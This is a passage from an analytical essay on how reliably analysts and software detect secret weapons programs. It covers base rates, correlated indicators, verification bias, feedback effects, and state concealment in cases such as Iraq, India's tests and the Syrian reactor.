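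When American analysts predicted in 1957 and 1958 that a country would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, they were right 14 times out of 32, or 44 percent. In the 1960s they were right 43 times out of 51, or 84 percent. These percentages are positive predictive values for human analysts, and the later one is far higher than any in mammography.

The percentages in the appendix imply that the countries were proliferating, or later did, in about 37 percent of all the assessments. That is a very high base rate, and it made the analysts' work much easier. The same figures imply that their sensitivity was about 77 percent in both periods while their specificity rose from 28 to 92 percent, so they improved by raising fewer false alarms. If analysts as accurate as those of the 1960s had judged a group in which only one country in a hundred was proliferating or later would, about 9 percent of their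 warnings would have been right.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The assessments repeatedly cover the same few dozen countries, with 20 each for West Germany and Japan, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than the total. The scoring also excluded about a fifth of the assessments because they used words such as "might" or "possibly", which analysts probably chose for the difficult cases.

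Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, gives a more favorable count: British and American proliferation estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and continental European ones only half the time. But we can learn little about alerts from the percentage of correct answers, because if few countries want the bomb, an agency that always answers "no" will also score well.

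Syria provides a rare site-level count. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the chemical weapons ban, has visited 20 locations there since March 2025. According to the OPCW (2026), at least two of the locations its teams visited in 2025 could be sites Syria should have declared. The number may rise because OPCW experts are still reviewing tens of thousands of pages of documents. If one in ten suspect sites is real, about two-thirds of the hypothetical system's alerts will be correct.

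Harmless suspects are on the list because some of their features worried analysts, and those features are likely to fool the software too. If the software's specificity among suspects fell from 95 to 70 percent, only a quarter of its alerts would be real.

Accepting this reply also means losing much of the promised benefit of Pierson's machine-first searching. An agency that used software only on existing suspects would get more believable alerts but would not find a site in a country it trusts.

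### Adding a second indicator

A system can instead require more evidence. The invented system flags 90 percent of real sites and 5 percent of harmless ones, so a real site is 18 times as likely to trigger an alert. By Bayes' rule, each independent alert multiplies the odds by 18. With ten real sites among 10,000 facilities, the odds that any one facility is a real site start at 1 to 999. One alert raises them to 18 to 999, and a second, from a different and equally accurate test, raises them to 324 to 999, or a 24 percent chance.

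Independence here means that a false alarm from one test doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. In practice, tests often aren't independent. A vaccine factory may have fermenters, special ventilation and a guarded fence, so a system that analyzes satellite images and one that analyzes purchase records may both flag it for the same innocent reason. The last column of the table assumes that the second test flags half of the harmless facilities that the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5 percent, while still detecting 90 percent of the real sites.

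| Real sites among 10,000 | Real after one alert | Real after two independent alerts | Real after two correlated alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 50 | 8% | 62% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 24% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

The best way to deal with the rarity of real sites is to look for two independent alerts, which together can turn a weak lead into a strong one. If the tests are correlated, most of that gain disappears. An analyst who multiplied the odds as if the tests were independent would report a 24 percent chance that a site was real when the true chance was 3 percent. Requiring both alerts also lowers detection to 81 percent of real sites.

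Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a model that combines signs of nuclear proliferation and tries to account for correlations among them. According to PNNL, they grouped related variables in tree diagrams and looked for correlations with a time lag, since a country acquires nuclear weapons in phases over several years. They then set the model's parameters using the judgment of the laboratory's own experts and validated it on existing datasets. The approach is sensible, but any errors in those datasets also affect the validation, and the experts presumably knew which countries had built the bomb, which may have influenced their judgment.

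Human analysts can also create correlation. Those assessing Iraq paid more attention to magnet purchases once they had decided what the aluminum tubes were for, so the purchases confirmed that conclusion less strongly than they appeared to.

### Giving a range

An agency that doesn't know the base rate could say so and give a range. For the invented system, it might report that an alert has a 0.2 to 15 percent chance of being real, depending on whether there are 1 or 100 sites to find. A second independent alert would raise that range to between 3 and 77 percent.

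Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. If finding a weapons site is worth a thousand times the cost of another satellite image, even an alert with a 0.2 percent chance of being right justifies ordering the image. Accusing a government requires far more than a 15 percent chance. Not knowing the base rate is a serious problem only when the range includes the point at which the decision would change. A range of 3 to 77 percent could easily include that point for a request to inspect a site.

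An unknown base rate is less of a problem for ranking facilities. If analysts have no other reason to suspect one facility more than another, the one with stronger evidence comes first whatever the base rate. They can work down the list without knowing how many weapons sites it contains, though they won't know when to stop.

The range is hard to check. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the usual solution is to evaluate many such judgments together. An agency could do the same with its alerts if it recorded a probability for each one and eventually learned the outcomes of enough of them.

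### Data that would narrow the disagreement

Specificity is the easiest quantity to measure because harmless facilities are plentiful. An agency could run its software on facilities known to be harmless and count the false alarms. To measure a specificity of 95 percent to within half a percentage point, it would need about 7,300 facilities, so it would have to include ordinary factories and laboratories as well as nuclear plants. Running two indicators on the same facilities would also show how often both raise a false alarm at the same one, and therefore whether the second or third column of percentages is closer to the truth.

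A register of high-containment laboratories would show how many exist, a total that is now missing. Publishing the results of every inspection of a suspect site, including sites that turned out to have no weapons program, would give an idea of the base rate among suspect sites.

The most informative step would be to draw 100 alerts at random and investigate each one until its cause is clear. If all 100 sampled alerts from the invented system proved innocent, there would almost certainly be far fewer than 100 real sites among the 10,000 facilities. There could still be ten, because such a sample would then contain no real site about one time in seven. Agencies prefer to follow the most alarming leads, but those reveal little about the other alerts. Few governments would give outsiders the access that OPCW teams have had in Syria, where they have visited sites, taken samples and interviewed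 experts from the old chemical weapons program.

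## Missing ground truth and feedback

Analysts rarely find out whether they were right about a suspected weapons site, which is why an agency would learn so much from investigating 100 random alerts. Radiologists and airport officers find out more often, and their error rates can be calculated only because those answers exist. A lack of answers may also change how people search and judge.

### How each field learns the truth

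A biopsy confirms a cancer within weeks, but a screening program has to wait for missed cancers to surface before the next round. In the Swedish trial, the 80.5 percent sensitivity with the software comes from about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers. Counting only the cancers confirmed after a recall would have put sensitivity at 100 percent both with and without the software.

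Airports open bags that officers find suspicious and use planted targets to estimate how often officers miss threats in the rest. Weapons monitoring has no such routine. Analysts learn about the sites they passed over through defectors, captured documents, a change of government or a war, and even then the information may be incomplete.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for about 65 years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start to a secret decree of 1928. Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the work between the world wars, although a Soviet marshal said in a 1938 speech that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a bacteriological attack in kind. German intelligence officers learned more by questioning Soviet prisoners of war. American forces captured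 two of these officers in 1945 and got a lot of information from them, some of it wrong.

Around 1972, the year the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, Soviet leaders started a second, much larger biological weapons effort based on genetic engineering. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, it included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

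Outsiders had reason to suspect the Soviet program long before they could prove it existed. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. The United States raised the matter publicly in 1980, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years about who was right. The full size of the program emerged only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty. An analyst who assessed a Biopreparat institute in 1975 would therefore have waited at least 14 years for good evidence of whether the assessment was right.

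Zilinskas writes that all the Soviet documents on the offensive biological weapons program remain classified, and that the military officers who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or what it was for. Most of what we know comes from scientists and administrators on the civilian side, who lacked the clearances to learn about top-level decisions and picked up some of their information informally from military colleagues. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to saying that the program was purely defensive. Outsiders still can't enter the military institutes, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled the program it inherited.

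How much ground truth this case provides depends on the question. The Soviet Union certainly had an offensive program in 1980, so a researcher could score old assessments of whether it did. Scoring assessments of what a particular institute was doing that year would be harder. Whether Russia has a program today is still a matter of assessment, so researchers can't use that question to measure how accurate analysts are now.

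It can be just as hard to establish that a country has no program. President Richard Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and most of the documents explaining the decision are now open. Yet *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Soviet officials apparently increased their production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. The historians who reached this finding, including Zilinskas, say only that the belief "may have led to" the expansion. If they are right, the false belief persisted after a public announcement that should have ended it.

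### Checking only the flagged cases

Suppose there are 20 secret weapons programs and an agency's system flags 12 of them. Investigators confirm all 12. A defecting scientist reveals one of the other eight, and seven stay hidden. The agency now knows of 13 programs, so it records a sensitivity of 12 out of 13, or 92 percent. The true sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The table shows how the recorded figure depends on how many of the eight missed programs come to light.

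| Missed programs that come to light | Programs the agency knows of | Recorded sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% |
| 1 | 13 | 92% |
| 2 | 14 | 86% |
| 4 | 16 | 75% |
| 8 | 20 | 60% |

The less an agency learns about its misses, the better its system looks. A much worse system that flagged only five of the 20 programs would appear to have a perfect record if the agency never learned of the other 15.

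In general, if *S* is the true sensitivity and *r* is the share of missed programs that come to light, then

*recorded sensitivity* = *S* ÷ [*S* + *r* × (1 − *S*)]

An agency could work backward to the true figure if it knew *r*, but *r* depends on how many programs are still hidden, which the agency doesn't know. In mammography, *r* is close to 1 for cancers that cause symptoms before the next screening, because registries record nearly all of them.

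Checking flagged cases gives an unbiased estimate of the positive predictive value, as long as investigators resolve every flag or a random sample of them. But the records from those checks can't support a claim that the system misses very little.

Retraining the software on the agency's records can also make it worse. Of the 13 examples of weapons programs in those records, 12 will be ones the software already recognizes, and the seven hidden programs will be labeled as harmless sites. The software will then learn to ignore the features it needs to detect. Transpara's developers could avoid some of this because they had old mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed, but an intelligence agency would have only one such example.

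### What feedback does to people who search

The lack of feedback may have one advantage, since people searching for rare targets seem to miss more of them when someone tells them after every image whether they were right.

The main evidence is the July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the same one that showed how much stricter people become when targets are rare. Each of its 62 effects compares searches for a rare target (present in 1 to 30 percent of images) with searches for a common one (present in 40 to 60 percent). The researchers measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the shift in people's criterion divided by how much the criterion varied among participants.

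The average shift was *g* = −1.80, where the minus sign means people became stricter. This number is in units of the variation among people, so it can't be used directly in the model with two bell curves, where the unit is the variation among images. The 95 percent prediction interval for similar future experiments runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so nearly all of them should find that people become stricter, but the shift could be anywhere from slight to very large. The average difference in people's ability to tell targets from other things was only 0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37.

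Feedback after every image enlarged the shift in criterion by 0.97 (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, which makes people expect targets even less. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in jobs where feedback is limited or absent.

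The effect probably doesn't disappear without feedback, however. If the overall average shift is 1.80 and feedback adds 0.97, the average shift without feedback should be at least about 0.8, which is still large. This figure is rough because the feedback estimate is very imprecise.

The finding on feedback is also less secure than the main result. The researchers ran 24 regressions to see what changed the size of the effects, and only two gave statistically significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. They had predicted this result, which makes it more credible, but the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero. Most of the comparison is also between experiments that may have differed in other ways.

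Caruso and colleagues think the signs of publication bias more likely come from real differences among the experiments, and that unpublished results would not overturn an effect this large. But leaving those results out could still make 1.80 an overestimate. The experiments also rarely used targets as scarce as weapons programs.

Hardly anyone has tested delayed feedback, and this is the most frustrating gap for intelligence work. An agency could never tell analysts after every image whether they were right, so the most it could offer is some kind of delayed summary. Summaries at the end of a block of images had no reliable effect, but all six comparisons came from one publication.

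### Sorting ambiguous things

In the searches that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, the experimenter decided in advance what counted as a target. People can react to rarity in the opposite way when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a target.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue and never learned whether they were right. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. The researchers then made blue dots rarer for some students, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who kept seeing the same mixture did not change their judgments.

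Six more studies tested how robust this effect was. It persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when they told people to be consistent, and when they paid them to be consistent. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. In the last study, people played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

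That last task is the most like an analyst's, because people were applying a concept to a written description. An analyst reading about a fermentation plant also has no fixed standard for judging whether it is "suspicious".

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested whether feedback explains why people become stricter in some experiments and looser in others. They repeated the blue and purple dot task online. Each person did it once with feedback after every dot and once without, and both times the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent partway through. People became stricter about what they called blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

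Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can track. Someone without feedback notices only that "no" has become the usual answer, suspects they have become too strict, and starts to say "yes" more often. Someone with feedback can see their errors, more of which are false alarms when targets are rare, and so says "yes" less often.

The order of the two conditions mattered. People who had just done the task with feedback tended to keep their stricter standard after the feedback stopped, and in the experiment with shapes their standard did not loosen at all. Training with feedback may therefore help or harm later work without it.

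Results from more realistic tasks are less dramatic. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people became stricter with feedback but only slightly looser without it, a change that could be due to chance. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither changed reliably without it. So without feedback, people commonly become looser when judging dots and simple shapes, but this effect may disappear in professional work.

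| Task when targets become rare | Feedback after every decision | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a defined target | Much stricter | Usually stricter, but less so |
| Sorting ambiguous items | Stricter | Looser, or no clear change |

### What this might mean for analysts

If analysts respond in the same way, they may miss fewer targets in image searches than the screening experiments suggest, because many of those experiments gave constant feedback. They may also be too quick to call a site suspicious when the evidence is ambiguous and real cases are rare. Both are inferences from experiments with volunteers and medical staff, and nobody has tested them on analysts judging weapons sites.

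A lack of immediate feedback may not keep people from missing more targets when targets are rare. The American radiologists missed more of the inserted cancers in their clinic than in a test session, even though they did not learn the answer after each clinic mammogram. Perhaps this is because radiologists already know from training that cancer is rare.

Radiologists also hear mostly about the women they recall, the great majority of whom are healthy. This selective feedback might push them toward a stricter criterion, even though it comes late and covers few cases. An analyst whose flags keep leading to dairies and power stations would be in the same position, while one who never hears what became of a flag would be closer to the students sorting dots. The criteria used in two offices with the same software and images could drift in opposite directions, depending on what feedback their analysts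 get on flags.

The feedback that reaches analysts often comes from scandals. They hear about a miss after a surprise attack, or a false alarm after a war over weapons that did not exist. Experiments suggest that such lopsided feedback can shift people's criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. An agency that reacts to each scandal might swing between misses and false alarms without getting better at telling weapons sites from harmless ones.

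A large survey suggests that national security officials lean toward false positives. Friedman collected about 63,000 probability judgments from 1,894 officials, most of them at military colleges. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 58 percent of the time. This result fits the idea that people without feedback judge too many ambiguous cases to be positive, but supports it only weakly, because Friedman did not vary how often the statements were true or whether the officials received feedback. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who took the same kind of survey were about as overconfident, so the cause may have little to do with intelligence work.

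### When to trust experience

An experienced analyst might reply that years of looking at suspicious sites have taught them to recognize a weapons program. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when to believe such a claim. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had spent his showing how well experts use it.

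Kahneman and Klein argue that a person's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains reliable cues to the answer and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because there are usually early signs and the commander has seen many burning buildings. A stock trader lacks reliable cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein add that feeling sure is a poor guide, because a wrong intuition can feel exactly like a right one.

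The first condition probably holds for nuclear programs, which need distinctive equipment, but much less for biological ones. The second condition is much harder to meet, because an analyst may go a whole career without seeing one confirmed secret program from beginning to end.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and spread the disease by not washing between patients. Conversely, if an analyst's warning leads to diplomatic pressure and the government quietly gives up its program, the warning will look like a false alarm.

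Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which put photo interpreters among the professions in which experienced people performed well and intelligence analysts among those in which they did not. The review is old and its categories are broad, but this division matches the difference between finding an object, which a better image can often confirm, and judging its purpose.

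The same analyst often does several kinds of work and may be skilled at only some of them, so it makes little sense to ask whether an analyst is an expert in general. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a reactor specialist could deserve a great deal of trust about what a building contains and much less about what its owner is planning.

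### Keeping score

Some intelligence judgments get a clear answer, and scoring them is practical. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In internal drafts, the analysts had attached a number to each forecast, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Outside experts then determined what had happened.

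Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074. They were also underconfident: events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in about 2,000 forecasts that analysts expressed in words.

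The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Friedman's. The officials in Friedman's survey answered on their own, with nothing at stake. A manager, and often colleagues, reviewed each Canadian forecast, and the analyst had to defend it. Such review may well make people more cautious, though neither study tested that directly.

The 94 percent figure does not apply to weapons programs. The forecasts concerned political events that would usually be settled within a year, and many were predictions that nothing would change. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague, so Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results. (Counting them as partly right or wrong raised the average score only to 0.090.) They also excluded the quarter of all judgments that explained something instead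 of predicting it, a category that would include "This building is part of a weapons program."

Researchers have scored judgments about nuclear intentions for one period, because many of the countries involved eventually either built a bomb or clearly did not. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* attributes the improvement in American assessments between the late 1950s and the 1960s to learning from early failures. If that explanation is correct, an agency can learn from feedback that takes years to arrive. Such learning seems harder with biological weapons, because the agency may never find out whether its judgments were right.

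Few agencies keep such scores. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted doing so, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies have also adopted training methods and judgment aids on the word of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether they work. An analyst's training may therefore not make up for the missing feedback.

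Even brief feedback can help. In Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Officials also showed similar biases whether the questions were about the present or the future, and whether they answered in numbers or words. An agency could therefore use a short quiz with known answers to learn about its analysts' biases, though the quiz would not measure how well they recognize a weapons site.

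### Planting test cases

An agency could create cases whose answers it knows. Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping a limited number of control cases into a medical expert's normal work and giving immediate feedback on them. These cases would also measure how well the expert is doing. An intelligence agency could insert old images of known nuclear sites, or edit a suspicious building into a new image, and count how many the analysts and their software find.

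The number of cases needed is manageable. If analysts actually find 75 percent of such sites, about 72 planted ones would be enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. An analyst who reviews 5,000 images a year would see fewer than two planted sites a week. Planting them would also raise the share of images containing a target to about 1.4 percent, which might keep analysts more alert.

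The planted cases test analysts only on what the designers think to plant. If every one is a reactor with a cooling tower, the results won't show whether analysts can find a centrifuge plant in a warehouse. Analysts may also learn to recognize the edited images. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how people respond to feedback on only some of their cases, so an agency would have to check whether the planted cases made analysts more or less willing to flag real ones.

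Testing judgments of purpose would require a whole invented file of purchases, publications and intercepted messages. This is possible in a training exercise, but mixing the file into live work would be dangerous because a fake report could reach a policymaker before anyone withdrew it.

### Old cases with known answers

Using declassified cases would avoid the need to forge evidence. An agency could give analysts the file on a country as it stood on a given date, ask for the probability that the country had a weapons program, and compare the answer with what investigators learned later. The file would contain the real confusion of the time, including reports that turned out to be wrong. A fair test would also need files on suspected countries that had no program, since otherwise an analyst could score perfectly by always answering 100 percent.

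The main weakness is that we can test only on programs that became known. We can use the Soviet program partly because senior scientists defected. If nobody defected from a program and it left no documents for others to find, it isn't in the archive. A score based on old cases would have the same bias as the recorded 92 percent, and would be most misleading about the best-hidden programs. Analysts would also recognize the famous cases, as language models do.

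Old cases are therefore better for practice and for comparing methods than for estimating how many programs an agency misses. If analysts who list several explanations for a purchase do better on 30 old files than analysts who don't, that result is useful even if the files are unrepresentative.

An agency can also get answers sooner by asking smaller questions. An analyst who believes that a new reactor is meant for making plutonium might give only a 10 percent chance that power lines will connect it to the grid within three years. Satellite images will show whether they do, and after a hundred such forecasts the agency will know roughly how often events happen when the analyst gives them a 10 percent chance. The analyst could still be good at predicting construction and bad at inferring its purpose. A government that knew analysts were watching for power lines could also build them to disguise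 the reactor's purpose.

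## Denial and deception by states

A government can disguise a weapons program in response to what analysts look for, for example by building power lines to disguise a reactor. Tumors don't respond this way, so radiologists can publish every sign they look for without changing how the next patient's cancer will look. A state can read a list of the signs analysts look for and avoid them, so a detector's results on past cases may be a poor guide to how it will do on the next one.

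Intelligence officers call such behavior denial and deception. Denial keeps true information from the observer. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce 2020), a history of American work on the problem, defines deception as putting false or misleading material, or true material chosen to mislead, into the channels that analysts use, including social media. Denial lowers sensitivity, and deception can lower specificity as well, because decoys cause false alarms.

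Suppose software finds 90 percent of the weapons sites in a test archive. Its chance of finding the next site could be lower, even if the archive included every past site, because the new site's designers can study how earlier ones were discovered.

Deception by states also makes public testing awkward. Researchers can publish the kinds of tumor a hospital's software misses without harming the hospital, but an agency that published what its own software misses would help states hide their weapons programs. The AI verification system that President Trump wants everyone to trust would have the same problem, because governments would want to examine it first, and in doing so they would learn what it is designed to detect.

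### What silence is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret program, and a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity raises no alert. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would have programs, and the system would miss 10 of them. It would also raise no alert for 855 of the 900 countries without programs. So 10 of the 865 countries with no alert would have a program, and the analyst should lower the probability to about 1.2 percent.

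If the countries with programs conceal them well enough to cut sensitivity to 30 percent, the system misses 70 of the 100. Then 70 of 925 silent results, or about 7.6 percent, come from countries with programs. A silent result looks the same to the analyst at either sensitivity, and anyone who relied on the 90 percent from the test archive would report less than a sixth of the true risk.

By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of a program by

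(1 − *sensitivity*) ÷ *specificity*

When a system with 90 percent sensitivity raises no alarm, the odds that a site hides a weapons program drop to about a tenth of what they were. With 30 percent sensitivity, they drop only to about three-quarters. If concealment pushed sensitivity down to 5 percent, the same as the false alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would give the analyst no information. Below 5 percent, it would be slightly suspicious, because hidden sites would trigger alarms less often than innocent ones.

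Some states hide weapons programs better than others, so a clean result mostly rules out the poorly hidden ones. If half of programs are well hidden, and the system detects 30 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest, a clean result lowers the probability of a program to about 4.5 percent. Seven in eight of the programs the system misses are well hidden.

### Smugglers at the checkpoint

Baggage screening resembles weapons detection more closely than mammography does, because smugglers hide things on purpose and can learn from other smugglers' arrests. But the airport chooses the scanner, makes every passenger put their bags through it, and can open any bag. A foreign government decides what to leave in view of a satellite and can refuse inspections.

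Even with these advantages, American checkpoints missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 67 of 70 covert tests in 2015, carried out by Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that government officials confirmed the figure. With only 70 attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percent.

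Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that John Roth, the department's inspector general, later told Congress that the testers were auditors without "any specialized background or training." 50SkyShades' *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing* reports that Roth described failures of technology, procedure and people in Senate testimony about tests at eight airports.

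The checkpoints missed 96 percent of the targets, compared with 30 percent for the volunteers in the 2005 baggage experiment when targets were rarest. The gap cannot all be attributed to concealment, because the covert tests covered everything that can go wrong at a checkpoint, while the experiment covered only people looking at pictures. Still, the comparison suggests that laboratory error rates can greatly understate those at a real checkpoint.

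Airports can measure how well they detect people who are trying to evade screening. An intelligence agency could run a similar test by having one team disguise a harmless building in its own country and another search for it, though this test would have the same limits as other planted cases.

### Iraq's uranium program before 1991

Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq put an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion of equipment and labor into a secret nuclear program with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. These figures come from *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams after the Gulf War. Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation, which uses strong magnets to sort heavier atoms from lighter ones. The United States used this method during the Second World War and later abandoned it.

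Davis and Kay call the failure to consider this method a "major prewar intelligence error" by national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes two assumptions behind the error. Agencies thought that modern surveillance would detect such a large plant, which used so much power, early in its development, and that nobody would choose an obsolete technology. In effect, they assumed that surveillance had a sensitivity close to 100 percent, in which case finding no plant would have been strong evidence that none existed.

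They had seen the main plant, at Tarmiya, but during the war they thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. Its importance became clear only after an American plane, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets at it and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Inspectors later ruled out both guesses, and a defector who said he had been an engineer on the project helped them work out what the plant was for.

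IAEA inspectors had also been visiting Tuwaitha, the research center where Iraq developed the method, but their job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could have asked for a special inspection but had never done so anywhere. A clean report from Tuwaitha was therefore correct about the declared material but did not cover the rest of the site.

It is hard to say how much Iraqi concealment contributed to this failure. Iraq seems to have chosen to enrich uranium with magnets mostly because it had cheap electricity and thought it could master the technology. However, it decided against gaseous diffusion partly because it expected the purchases it required to attract attention. If other states also avoid methods they expect to attract attention, the methods that observers know how to detect will become less common among undiscovered programs.

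Discovery was slow in Iraq even with inspectors in the country. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that major revelations followed the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in August 1995. They included a crash program that Iraq had started five years earlier.

### India's nuclear tests

In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The pictures were confusing, and government analysts argued by email about what some cables were for. In December the American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned against a test, according to declassified documents collected by Burr (2013), and India did not go ahead with one.

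India's new government exploded several nuclear devices at Pokhran on May 11 and 13, 1998, and American agencies had not anticipated the tests. Burr writes that India had learned from 1995 and concealed its work far better. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, says more cautiously that the earlier protest "may" have given India insight into what the United States could see.

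If Burr is right, acting on one detection made the next one harder. Telling a woman about her cancer does not make later cancers harder to find. Whether the 1995 warning was worth making later detection harder depends on what it achieved. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, credits American pressure with stopping a test, but Burr thinks Rao had authorized only the preparations and was not going to approve the test itself.

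The surprise had causes besides concealment. The new governing party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, yet a CIA paper from April 1998 suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. According to Burr, satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analyzed them in time. This supports Pierson's case for machine-first detection, since software could have gone through the waiting images. But software trained on the 1995 preparations would have searched for the activity that India had learned to hide.

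### The Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Seven months later, American officials told reporters that it had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) explains how they identified it.

American agencies had known for years that North Korean nuclear specialists were dealing with senior Syrians. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in one region of eastern Syria, searched satellite images and found a large building that nobody could identify. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The images showed no sign of a large electrical supply, heavy ventilation or a cooling system.

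The officials never mentioned a cooling tower. The reactor was to take its cooling water from the river, so it did not need one. A detector trained on cooling towers would have correctly reported none and missed the reactor, even if its sensitivity for towers had been 100 percent in every test. Training it on the closest known example, the Yongbyon reactor, would not have helped, because that reactor did have a tower. The nuclear experts who did well on Sandia's cooling-tower task would also have had no tower to recognize.

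Change detection would probably have done better. It might well have flagged a big new building in the desert, along with other new buildings in the region. The site would then have been a candidate, and the satellite search got no further than that.

Photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building, settled the matter. American intelligence obtained them in the spring of 2007, and analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in them to the satellite images. Almost a decade of monitoring had been inconclusive until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. opens dossier on Syrian facility*.

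The photographs also changed how analysts interpreted other evidence. The site had no power lines, which counted against its being a reactor while the building was unidentified. Once analysts knew it was a reactor, the missing lines showed that it was not for generating electricity and so pointed toward plutonium production.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons. They believed it was for weapons because they could see no other use for the plutonium, but they had not found the other parts of a weapons program. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

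We know about Iraq, India and Syria because their secrets came out, so the three cases can't show how often concealment succeeds.

### Planted evidence

Around 1990, Libya staged what looked like a serious fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence analysts initially reported it as genuine. An analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception discovered the ruse by comparing the competing explanations. Bruce writes that the plant was intact and still producing. Better detection software would not have prevented the mistake, because the smoke was real and the analysts had misjudged its cause.

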